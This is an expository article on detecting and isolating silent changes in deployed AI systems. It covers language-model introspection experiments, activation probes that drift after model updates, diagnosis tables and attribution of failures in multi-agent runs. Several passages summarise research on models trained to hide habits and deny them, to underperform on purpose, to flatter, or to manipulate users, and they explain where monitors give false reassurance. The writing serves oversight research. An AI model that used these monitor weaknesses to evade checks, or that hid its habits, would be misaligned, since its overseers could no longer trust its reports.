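How weak depends on how often a fault also disables the check. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system has a fault. A separate checker misses 20% of faults and raises a false alarm on 5% of healthy systems. The system's own check is equally good, except that half of all faults disable it, and it then always reports that nothing is wrong. The chance of a fault after each result is

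| Who checks | After a clean report | After a reported problem |
|---|---|---|
| A separate checker | 2.3% | 64% |
| The system itself | 6.6% | 47% |

If every fault disabled the check, a clean report would provide no reassurance. A reported problem is still worth investigating in this example, so the argument applies mainly to clean reports.

### Where the premises fail

The first premise is true when someone asks a language model about itself, because the same weights produce both the work and the assessment. It need not be true of a whole product, because an agent can run a separate program that computes a checksum, a short number derived from the contents of a file, and compares it with the one recorded when the weights were released. New weights do not change how that program works. But the checksum does not detect changes to the prompt or the serving software, and the agent still has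 to run the program and report the result correctly, so it is safer for the program to report directly to the operator.

Stored reference answers also help. A model that has become worse at arithmetic may still be able to detect that today's answer differs from last month's, and a few lines of code can make the comparison without the model. The reference answers must be stored where the system cannot edit them. If an agent keeps them in notes that it rewrites, they may change along with its behavior.

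The second premise is weaker for tasks that are easier to check than to do. A model that can no longer find the factors of 8,633 may still be able to check that 89 times 97 is 8,633. Such a check works only if the change is narrow. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 had largely stopped writing out its working, and it would probably also have skipped the steps when asked to check its answers. Some faults also affect judgement directly, so a model that flatters people may well approve of flattery in its own answers.

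The argument is therefore a reason to ask, for each kind of change, how much the system's work and its check on itself have in common. It does not prove that self-diagnosis is impossible.

### A robot that diagnosed a broken leg

Self-diagnosis can work well when the damaged part is separate from the part that does the checking. In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described a four-legged robot with eight motorised joints, a sensor for the angle of each joint, and two sensors for the tilt of its body. Its computer started without knowing how the limbs fitted together and learned this in 16 rounds:

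1. The robot made a movement and recorded how its body tilted.
2. The computer searched for 15 simulated bodies that would have tilted in about the same way, given the same motor commands.
3. It looked for a movement on which these candidates disagreed most, and the robot made that movement next.

The computer then used the best candidate to work out a gait. The real robot moved forward with it, though not exactly as far as the simulation predicted. When the lower part of one leg came off, the computer restarted the procedure from its old self-model. It found a model with a shorter leg that fitted the new readings, and used it to work out a different gait.

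The self-model worked as a nominal model because it could predict the tilt for any motor command. The computer had a record of every command it had sent, so the difference between predicted and measured tilt was a residual. The self-model was short, consisting mostly of the lengths and arrangement of a few limbs. Choosing the most informative movement is a form of active diagnosis, and in 30 runs of each method it found the right structure more often than random movements did. The computer still had the old self-model, and comparing it with the new one showed which part had changed.

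The conditions were favourable because the computer and the tilt sensors were undamaged, and after the damage the search changed only the sizes of the limbs. If a tilt sensor had failed, the computer might have inferred the wrong body shape from false readings. An unexpected reading or an outside signal could restart the procedure, so the experiment is better evidence that the robot could diagnose damage than that it would notice damage unprompted.

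### How well language models predict themselves

For a language model to do the same, it would need a description of its own behaviour accurate enough to predict what it will do. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this in *Strangers to Themselves*, using nine behavioural evaluations on twelve models and model settings. In one evaluation, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each academic subject when the user objected, and asked the model to predict these rates. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject.

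They scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one:

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
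| The model's answer about AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models' self-descriptions seem to reflect a rough theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about assistants, and little about the models' own habits. A silent change would leave that theory much the same. The newest models tested, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were not detectably better at describing themselves, although the data cannot rule out a small improvement. The self-descriptions were also flattering. Models predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

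Training can improve self-prediction. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that models trained to predict their own answers predicted them better than other models trained on the same data did, and adapted their predictions when their behaviour changed. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour, the training also changed that behaviour, so the models partly described their earlier versions. The two results may be compatible, because a model can perhaps work out how it would answer one question by starting to answer it, but it cannot work out that way how often it does something across many situations.

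### Behaviours that training has put in

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that some models can describe a habit they acquired in training without being trained to describe it. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of the earlier experiments on open-weight models. They trained one model to prefer risky gambles, another to write insecure code, and a third to manipulate people into saying a secret word without using the word itself. Then they asked the models questions such as whether the model prefers risk or safety, whether its code is secure, and which of ten words it wants the user to say.

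The model trained on gambles described itself correctly in 100% of its answers, the programming model in 82% to 85%, and the third model in 56% to 72%. Bozoukov and colleagues do not give a false-alarm rate for models without the training. As a rough control, they swapped the changes between the gambling and programming models, and only 10% to 22% of the answers matched.

These rates are high, but the experiments differ from noticing a silent change in two ways. A model trained to choose risk may just be choosing it again when asked whether it prefers risk or safety. Also, unlike a model in service, the models in the experiments were sometimes told that training had changed them and asked only in which direction.

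Researchers can also train a model to report what other training has done to it. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) took hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a different known habit, and trained one small add-on that makes each copy describe its own habit. They tested it on 56 models that had hidden, worrying habits and were trained to deny them. An investigating agent identified the habit in 59% of its attempts with the add-on, compared with 53% with the next best tool. An attempt counted as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses was right.

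False alarms were common in a harder test with two models trained to do badly on purpose. With the add-on attached, these models reported this kind of behavior in 33.0% of their answers, while similar models that did not behave this way reported it in 15.8% of theirs.

The add-on also worked better for new habits than for old ones. Models reported a habit in 22% to 26% of answers if they had acquired it after the add-on's training, and in 8% to 10% if the original model already had it. This is probably because the add-on had learned to treat the original model as normal, much as a predictor trained on faulty records learns the fault. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) describes a similar add-on that makes a model explain how further training changed its behaviour. In both cases, the researchers supplied the knowledge of the earlier version, since they chose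 the starting point and knew what they had changed.

### Concepts inserted into a model's activations

A more direct test is to interfere with a model while it is running and ask whether it notices. As a model reads text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded them while Claude models read a request to talk about a certain word, such as "bread". Subtracting the average for other words leaves a list of numbers, or vector, that represents the concept. Lindsey then added this vector to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation:

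```
concept vector       = activations for "bread" − average activations for other words
altered activations  = activations + strength × concept vector
```

The prompt explained that a researcher might insert a "thought" and asked whether the model detected one. To succeed, the model had to answer yes, name the right concept, and report the insertion before mentioning the word, since it could otherwise have inferred the insertion from its own text. With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time and gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an insertion.

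Failures were much more common than successes. When Lindsey inserted the vector for "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Stronger insertions produced confused or garbled text. The vectors did not make the model more likely to say yes in general, since it did not answer yes to unrelated questions more often.

The result was much weaker when Lindsey did not explain the procedure and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual. This test is closer to what a monitor would need, because a silent change comes without warning. Opus 4.1 said yes in 42% of trials with an insertion and in 20% without one, so a yes only about doubles the odds that something is wrong. The model's answer suggested that it had recognised the concept in only two of the 50 trials.

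Several studies in 2026 repeated the test on open-weight models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that the ability appears during the later training that teaches a model which of two answers people prefer. Models are also partly trained to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the direction in the activations that is linked to refusals, detection rose a great deal:

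| Model | Says it detects an insertion when there is one | Says so when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B before later training | 40% to 42% | 42% |
| Gemma 3 27B as released | 11% | 0% |
| The same model with the refusal direction removed | 64% | 7% |

A prompt can have a similar effect. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen model with 32 billion weights a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. The document raised the model's detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, and raised false alarms by only 0.6%. Even when the model's answer denied an insertion, its middle layers contained clear signs that it had detected one. A model's reports can thus reveal much less than an outside observer could read from its activations.

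Small models may only appear to notice changes in themselves. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that insertions made Llama 3.1 8B more likely to say yes to any question, including whether people can breathe underwater, and that this bias explained all of the model's apparent success at detecting the insertions.

### An oddity is not a change

Researchers also dispute what the larger models detect. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which they left the activations alone and put an odd instruction in the prompt, telling the model that it was obsessed with a particular subject. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported these instructions as inserted thoughts. Even when the researchers offered a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text, the models could not reliably distinguish manipulated text from manipulated activations. Singh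 and colleagues conclude that the models may have only a general sense that something is odd.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detecting an anomaly can count as introspection if the report depends on the internal change and is more than a direct translation of it into words. For fault diagnosis, whether this counts as introspection matters less than the confusion Singh and colleagues found between odd instructions and altered activations. An odd instruction is a disturbance and altered activations are a fault, so a monitor that cannot tell them apart will raise an alarm whenever a user writes something strange.

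A system can detect a fault without finding its cause. According to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), earlier evidence shows that models detect an intervention far more reliably than they identify it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) makes the same point in its title.

A larger problem is that a model may notice something odd now without being able to tell that it has changed since last month. An inserted concept is odd because it does not fit the rest of the conversation. New weights produce activations that are consistent with each other, and the model has no old activations to compare them with, so it could be quite different from its predecessor without detecting anything unusual.

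Within one conversation, a model does have a record of its earlier activations, because the serving software keeps them. In another experiment, Lindsey put the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. But if Lindsey had also inserted the concept of bread into the activations from just before the reply, the model tended to accept the word as intended. It was apparently comparing what it had written with those earlier activations.

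A model's record of its earlier activations does not survive a change of weights, because the new model computes its own activations even when it reads an old conversation. It can still learn about the change from saved answers or test scores, but it has no special advantage over an outside observer in reading them. Blandfort and Pawar gave models a history of their own measured behaviour and got an average correlation of 0.19. A different model given the same histories reached 0.28.

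### Reading the activations from outside

An operator with access to the activations can keep the record of earlier activity that the system lacks and compare it with new activity. The monitor still depends on signals from the system, but its alarm rule and reference record are stored separately, so the model's explanations cannot override an alarm.

The simplest reference is the average activation on trusted inputs, together with the usual variation around it. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a new set of activations, a, lies from that average, μ:

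```
distance² = (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)
```

The matrix Σ describes how much each activation varies and which activations vary together. Suppose two activations each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. If both are one unit above average, the distance is about 1. If one is a unit above and the other a unit below, the distance is about 4.5, because these two rarely move in opposite directions when the system is healthy. Like the PCA residual described earlier, the distance can reveal a change in the relation between activations even when each one is within its normal range.

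Mechanistic anomaly detection applies this idea to answers that look normal but that the model has reached in an abnormal way. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two small models to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of a set of names and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one from another set. They fitted detectors to easy questions with names from the first set. Then they tested the detectors on hard questions with new names of both kinds. These are the average AUCs across detectors, where 0.5 is guessing:

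| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Judging whether a text is positive | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The detectors worked well on arithmetic, but no detector worked for every task and model. Llama had learned the faulty rule for the last two tasks, so there was a change to detect. Detection was often much better in earlier versions of the test, which used only two names, probably because the detectors were partly recognising an unfamiliar name. Using several detectors would not help much, because the scores of some pairs had a correlation of 0.97 or more, and the detectors in those pairs would mostly miss the same cases.

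Persona vectors track one trait at a time, such as flattery, and as with any test of behaviour, somebody has to choose the trait first. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a description of the trait. The researcher averages the model's activations for answers that show the trait, then subtracts the average for answers that don't. An operator can then score new activations by how far they point in the resulting direction. If the score rises on a fixed set of prompts, the model's character may be shifting before anyone has noticed it in the text.

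### When the weights change under the monitor

All these monitors describe the activations of one set of weights, and the same activation values may mean something else after an update. Duan (2026) examined this in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* using probes, which are small classifiers that multiply each activation by a fixed factor and add up the results. The probes detected content such as harmful requests and personal information. Duan trained the probes on two small open-weight models, froze the probes, and tested them again after twelve kinds of model update.

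Storing the models' weights less precisely had little effect on existing probes, whose AUC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases. After the models were trained further, it fell that much in 43% to 54% of cases. Probes for personal information were affected most. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually still in the model but in a different direction.

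A monitor may give false reassurance when the model it watches changes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that as a model's activations drift during training, a frozen probe's score can fall even though the unwanted behaviour continues.

A probe can also start to raise too many false alarms when the model is updated. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and kept it fixed while they updated the model. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons, rising from 1.01% to 15.12% in the worst case, and fell by at least half in one. Yet the AUC never moved by more than 0.0058, and every probe would have passed Duan's criteria.

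The AUC misses the problem because it depends only on whether harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the order stays the same but more harmless prompts cross the threshold. With normally distributed scores, a rise of 1.3 standard deviations increases the false alarm rate from 1% to 15%. In the experiments, the spread of the scores also changed.

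The remedy is to keep a set of harmless prompts and rerun them on the model after each update. Shire and Kim used the new scores to estimate the false-alarm rate in their first group of updates. Their estimates flagged 92% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved, whereas a rule based on the AUC flagged only 2% of them. The estimates cleared 90% of the other cases. Rerunning the prompts regularly can also help reveal an unannounced update.

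Repairing the monitor is harder to judge. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, which repaired all 111 damaged probes that needed it. But Duan again measured success by AUC. When Shire and Kim tried one version of this repair, the false-alarm rate missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases, and another version missed it in 13. Resetting the threshold on the stored harmless prompts worked better, restoring the rate in all nine comparisons where they report the result. Resetting the threshold does not confirm that the probe still catches harmful requests. Checking that requires a stored set of harmful requests too.

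After an update, the operator also has to refit a distance-based monitor on activity that someone has confirmed is healthy, as with Dubey's step monitor.

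## Finding which part has changed

After an alarm, the operator knows that something has changed but not what, and the remedy depends on the cause. For example, restoring the old weights does not undo an edited prompt or repair a tool that returns wrong prices. Engineers call the search for the responsible part "isolation".

*Fault compensation effect in fault detection and isolation* (Bartyś, 2021) describes the usual approach. Engineers reduce each residual to a simple signal, for example 1 if it has crossed its threshold and 0 if it hasn't. The pattern of signals that a fault should produce is called its signature, and a table of all the signatures is called an incidence matrix. Engineers can't distinguish faults that have the same signature. Shared signatures are common in industry because most plants have fewer measurements than possible faults.

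The direction of the electric motor's residual is a finer kind of signature, but noise can turn the arrow towards the wrong fault. Gustafsson first scales the residual so that the noise is equally strong in every direction. With two possible faults, the probability of blaming the wrong one is then

```
P = Q( length × sin(angle / 2) )
```

Each arrow's length is the size of the fault's effect in standard deviations of the noise, the angle is between the two arrows, and Q(z) is the chance that a normal variable exceeds z. With a length of 4 and an angle of 60 degrees, the engineer blames the wrong fault 2% of the time. With the same length and an angle of 20 degrees, the error rate is 24%, so a fault that is easy to detect can still be hard to isolate.

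### Signatures for an AI system

For a deployed language model, an operator might run five tests and consider five causes. In this table, "yes" means that a change in that part can make the test fail, and "no" means that it cannot, apart from false alarms:

| Test | Model or serving stack | Harness | Inputs | Correct answers | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probes sent straight to the model | yes | no | no | no | no |
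| Fixed tasks run through the harness, with an exact check | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Statistics of live inputs | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Live outputs marked by a judge | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Real outcomes, such as disputed refunds | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

The judge is a person or a second model that grades the system's answers. If the right answer changes and the judge lacks that information, the judge will keep approving the old answer, so only real outcomes can reveal the change.

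All five columns differ, so an operator with all five tests could in principle isolate any single change, but few operators have all five. A company that buys a finished agent often can't send probes straight to the model, and without that row the columns for the model and the harness are identical. Real outcomes may take months to arrive, and until they do, a change in the correct answers looks exactly like a healthy system. If the operator also keeps no statistics on the inputs, new inputs look the same as a new judge.

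Some of the entries marked "no" are also doubtful. Users who get bad answers rephrase their requests, so a fault in the model can alter the live inputs. Counting only the first message of each conversation reduces this problem. A fixed task that downloads the latest version of a software library can fail because the library has changed.

### Conflicts and diagnoses

Matching results to a column works only if exactly one thing has changed. In 1987 Raymond Reiter, and separately Johan de Kleer and Brian Williams, published a more general method, known as consistency-based diagnosis. It requires a description of how the healthy parts behave, but none of how they fail:

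1. For each failed test, list the parts that cannot all be healthy, given the result. This list is a conflict, and at least one part on it must be faulty.
2. Look for sets of parts that include at least one member of every conflict. Mathematicians call these hitting sets, and each one is a possible diagnosis.
3. Keep the minimal ones, meaning those that would no longer explain every failure if one removed any part.

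Suppose the fixed tasks in the harness begin to fail. The check is exact and the tasks have not changed, so the conflict is {model, harness}. The live outputs also get bad marks from the judge, which adds the conflict {model, harness, inputs, judge}. There are two minimal diagnoses, the model alone and the harness alone. A new judge could explain the bad marks but not the failed tasks. A new judge together with a faulty harness is also possible, but that diagnosis isn't minimal because a faulty harness alone explains both failures.

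If the fixed tasks and the input statistics had failed instead, the conflicts would be {model, harness} and {inputs}. The minimal diagnoses would then be {model, inputs} and {harness, inputs}. No single column of the table fits those results, so an operator looking for one cause would not find one that explains them.

In the original example, the operator now sends the fixed probes straight to the model, and they pass. The fault could still be in the model rather than the harness, because a changed model may answer these particular probes as before. For example, a model that now loses track of long conversations could fail the tasks and still answer every short probe correctly. The pass therefore creates no conflict, and both diagnoses remain.

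Passing the probes rules out the model as the cause only if any model change that makes the tasks fail would also make the probes fail. Researchers call this an exoneration assumption. It is rarely certain, but the operator can estimate how close it is to being true. Suppose that either the model or the harness has changed, with equal probability, and that the probes fail 5% of the time when the model has not changed. If they detect 80% of the model changes that matter, a pass lowers the probability that the model is at fault from 50% to 17%. If they detect only 30%, a pass lowers that probability only to 42%.

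### Swapping one part at a time

An operator who has kept the old versions can do better by running the same tasks with each combination of old and new parts. If the old model restores the score in the new harness and the new model does badly even in the old one, the model is at fault. The results can also look like this:

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90% | 90% |
| New model | 90% | 80% |

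Here neither change does harm alone, and reversing either one fixes the problem. It makes little sense to blame one part, but the operator can still choose the change that is easier to reverse. Detecting a drop of this size takes about 155 tasks per combination, given the error rates used earlier and a separate random set of tasks for each combination.

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system that uses such replays. The system improves a customer-service agent for food delivery at the Chinese company Meituan. An outside model inspects the agent's conversations around the clock, and an independent reviewer must confirm each failure before the system assigns it to the agent's model, the written procedures or prompt, the tools or harness, the judge, or the infrastructure.

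To find the cause of a failure, the system replays the conversation where feasible, varying the model, the procedures and prompt, and the tools and harness independently. If this does not isolate the cause, the case stays labeled as having several causes or an unknown cause. Only failures caused by the model become training data, because training on other failures could teach the model to work around a broken tool. The system judges each conversation by the procedures in force at the time, so a new refund rule does not turn an old correct answer into an error.

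Over five rounds of training, the share of test conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. The drop suggests that the attributions were good enough to be useful, but it does not measure how often they were right, because the training method and the choice of data also contributed.

### Several changes at once

If a test that fails for either of two faults also fails when both are present, their combined signature has a "yes" wherever either fault's signature does. The five causes form ten pairs, and seven of these have the same signature as a single fault. For example, a faulty model and a faulty harness together look like a faulty model, because a faulty model can cause every test failure that a faulty harness can. In that case, an operator who restores the old weights will find that some tests still fail. Similarly, when the three faults in Claude Code overlapped,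 the caching bug remained for three more days after the reasoning effort was restored. It is therefore worth rerunning every test after each repair.

Two faults can also cancel. Bartyś's example is a water tank with a pump that fills it and a pipe that drains it. From the water level and how fast it is changing, a nominal model predicts how much water must be flowing in. The residual is the predicted inflow minus the measured one. A leak makes it negative, because more water is flowing in than the model can account for. A partly blocked outlet makes it positive:

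```
r = − f1 × αl × S × √(2g(L − Ll)) + f2 × α × S × √(2gL)
```

Here f1 is the area of the leak as a share of the outlet's area S, and f2 is the share of the outlet that is blocked. L is the height of the water above the outlet, Ll is the height of the leak above it, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The factors α and αl allow for the narrowing of the water jets. The residual is zero when

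```
f1 / f2 = (α / αl) × √( L / (L − Ll) )
```

If the water is one metre deep, the leak is 0.36 metres above the outlet, and the two jets narrow equally, the ratio is 1.25. A leak with a quarter of the outlet's area then exactly hides a 20% blockage, because the total outflow is unchanged.

In one of Bartyś's simulations, a blockage grew slowly for 56 hours and a leak for the last 42 of them, and the residual never crossed its threshold. With a second flow meter on the outlet, the monitor can calculate one residual that responds only to the leak and another that responds only to the blockage. Using these, it detected the blockage 23 hours into the simulation and the leak at 32 hours. The sign of a residual also helps to tell single faults apart, but it cannot reveal two faults whose effects on it cancel out. Bartyś considers exact cancellation fairly unlikely. It requires faults that push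 the same residual in opposite directions, and it differs from the masking described earlier, in which a controller corrects the output.

An AI system could have the same problem if a new model gives worse answers and a new judge marks them more generously. If the first change lowers the average mark by four points and the second raises it by four, the average stays the same. The operator can again solve this with a separate measurement, by keeping a set of old answers with known marks and having the judge mark them again. Only a change in the judge can affect the result. Adding this test to the table also reduces the number of pairs that look like a single fault from seven to four.

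Consistency-based diagnosis works well even when changes cancel each other out, because it doesn't use passed tests as evidence. For the same reason, it rules out very little. How precisely an operator can locate a change depends largely on how reliably a passed test shows that the parts it covers are unchanged.

### What a pass is worth in a self-driving car

Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, calculated this for the obstacle detection in Baidu's Apollo self-driving software, running in a driving simulator. They built on a theory of computers whose processors test one another, which Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020) had extended to perception in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*. Apollo's camera, radar and lidar (a laser scanner) each produce a list of obstacles, and a fourth module combines the lists. Eighteen tests compare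 these lists in pairs, checking the number, position and type of the obstacles.

There were 16 possible failures, such as a camera list with a missing pedestrian. A system is k-diagnosable if the test results always identify the failures correctly as long as there are no more than k of them. The value of k for Apollo depended on what the engineers assumed about a pass:

| What a pass means | Failures that the tests can always identify |
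|---|---|
| Nothing that the test covers has failed | up to 5 |
| Either nothing that the test covers has failed, or all of it has | up to 3 |
| Nothing can be concluded | 0 |

The middle row allows for two detectors missing the same obstacle, so their lists still match. In the bottom row, the engineers can't be sure of identifying even a single failure, although the car has the same sensors and runs the same 18 tests.

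These guarantees cover the worst case, and the results in simulated traffic were much better. A probabilistic method that learned how often each test is wrong correctly judged 93.3% of the possible failures. A simple rule that blamed whichever of two disagreeing modules was usually less reliable reached 92.4%, so knowing which module tends to fail was almost as useful as the more elaborate calculation. The operator of an AI system could learn which parts tend to fail from a record of past incidents.

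The probabilistic method was less accurate than the simple rule at detecting whether anything had failed (77% compared with 89%), because it sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm. It may be best to use a simple rule to raise the alarm and a probabilistic method to find the cause.

In another simulated scene, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it but the camera did not, so the monitor raised an alarm about seven seconds before the collision, and the car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. The deer then left the radar's field of view. For a few metres neither the camera nor the lidar detected it, so their lists of objects matched and the monitor reported no failure.

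### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Most research on fault isolation in AI agents starts from a single failed run and tries to identify the agent and the step that caused the failure. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. In each run, they looked for the earliest "decisive error", a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the runs.

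Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to find the errors in three ways. It either read the whole record at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half it judged to contain the mistake. The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time. A different method was best for naming the step, at 14.2%, compared with 11.6% for a random guess. On the longest records, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps.

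*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models and added its own method, which works out which steps use the results of earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one run, an agent fetched a table of films, a second agent left out one film when comparing two rankings, and the final answer was five instead of six. The method correctly identified the comparison, rather than the table or the final answer, as the source of the error.

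| Method | Agent, GPT-4o | Step, GPT-4o | Agent, GLM-5.2 | Step, GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record at once | 53.5% | 8.7% | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% | 54.9% | 31.5% |
| DeFA | not tested | not tested | 72.3% | 52.7% |

The two groups averaged their results differently, so small differences between the models mean little. Still, the newer model found the right step about twice as often with the same three methods. Tracing the dependencies added 21 points to the best of those methods, and DeFA also beat the best of four other recent methods by nine points. Finding the step remains harder than finding the agent, and *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the same gap for every method it compares.

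Part of the difficulty is that a failed run may not have one decisive step. The experts in the original study were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before they discussed them. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who labeled 289 runs independently disagreed about the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept an agent that began by writing code. The paper concludes that models did badly in earlier tests because those tests accepted only one answer. This can't be the whole explanation, since DeFA did much better on the same labels.

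A newer collection, Who&When Pro, avoids most of the ambiguity. According to *ReCast* (2026), it contains 12,326 failures, each made by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the run only if it then failed. On 300 of these runs, DeFA with GLM-5.2 found the right step 80.3% of the time. The simpler method of reading the whole record at once found it 69.7% of the time, compared with 17.9% on the older collection. Models are evidently good at finding a single inserted error, but these scores are little guide to runs in which several things go wrong.

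Finding the decisive error in a failure also doesn't show what has changed in the system. If an agent has always misread long tables, finding the step where it misread one does not explain why failures have become more common since last month. To explain that, the operator has to compare many failures from before and after the change. This can work even if individual failures are poorly attributed to agents. In the one hand-built system that Zhang and colleagues studied, all three attribution methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures overall.

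Suppose the share of failures that an attribution method traces to the web-search agent rises from 30% to 45%. If the tasks and the method have stayed the same, that agent is a good place to start looking. It has its own model, prompt and tools, so the operator still has to swap them one at a time to find which one changed.
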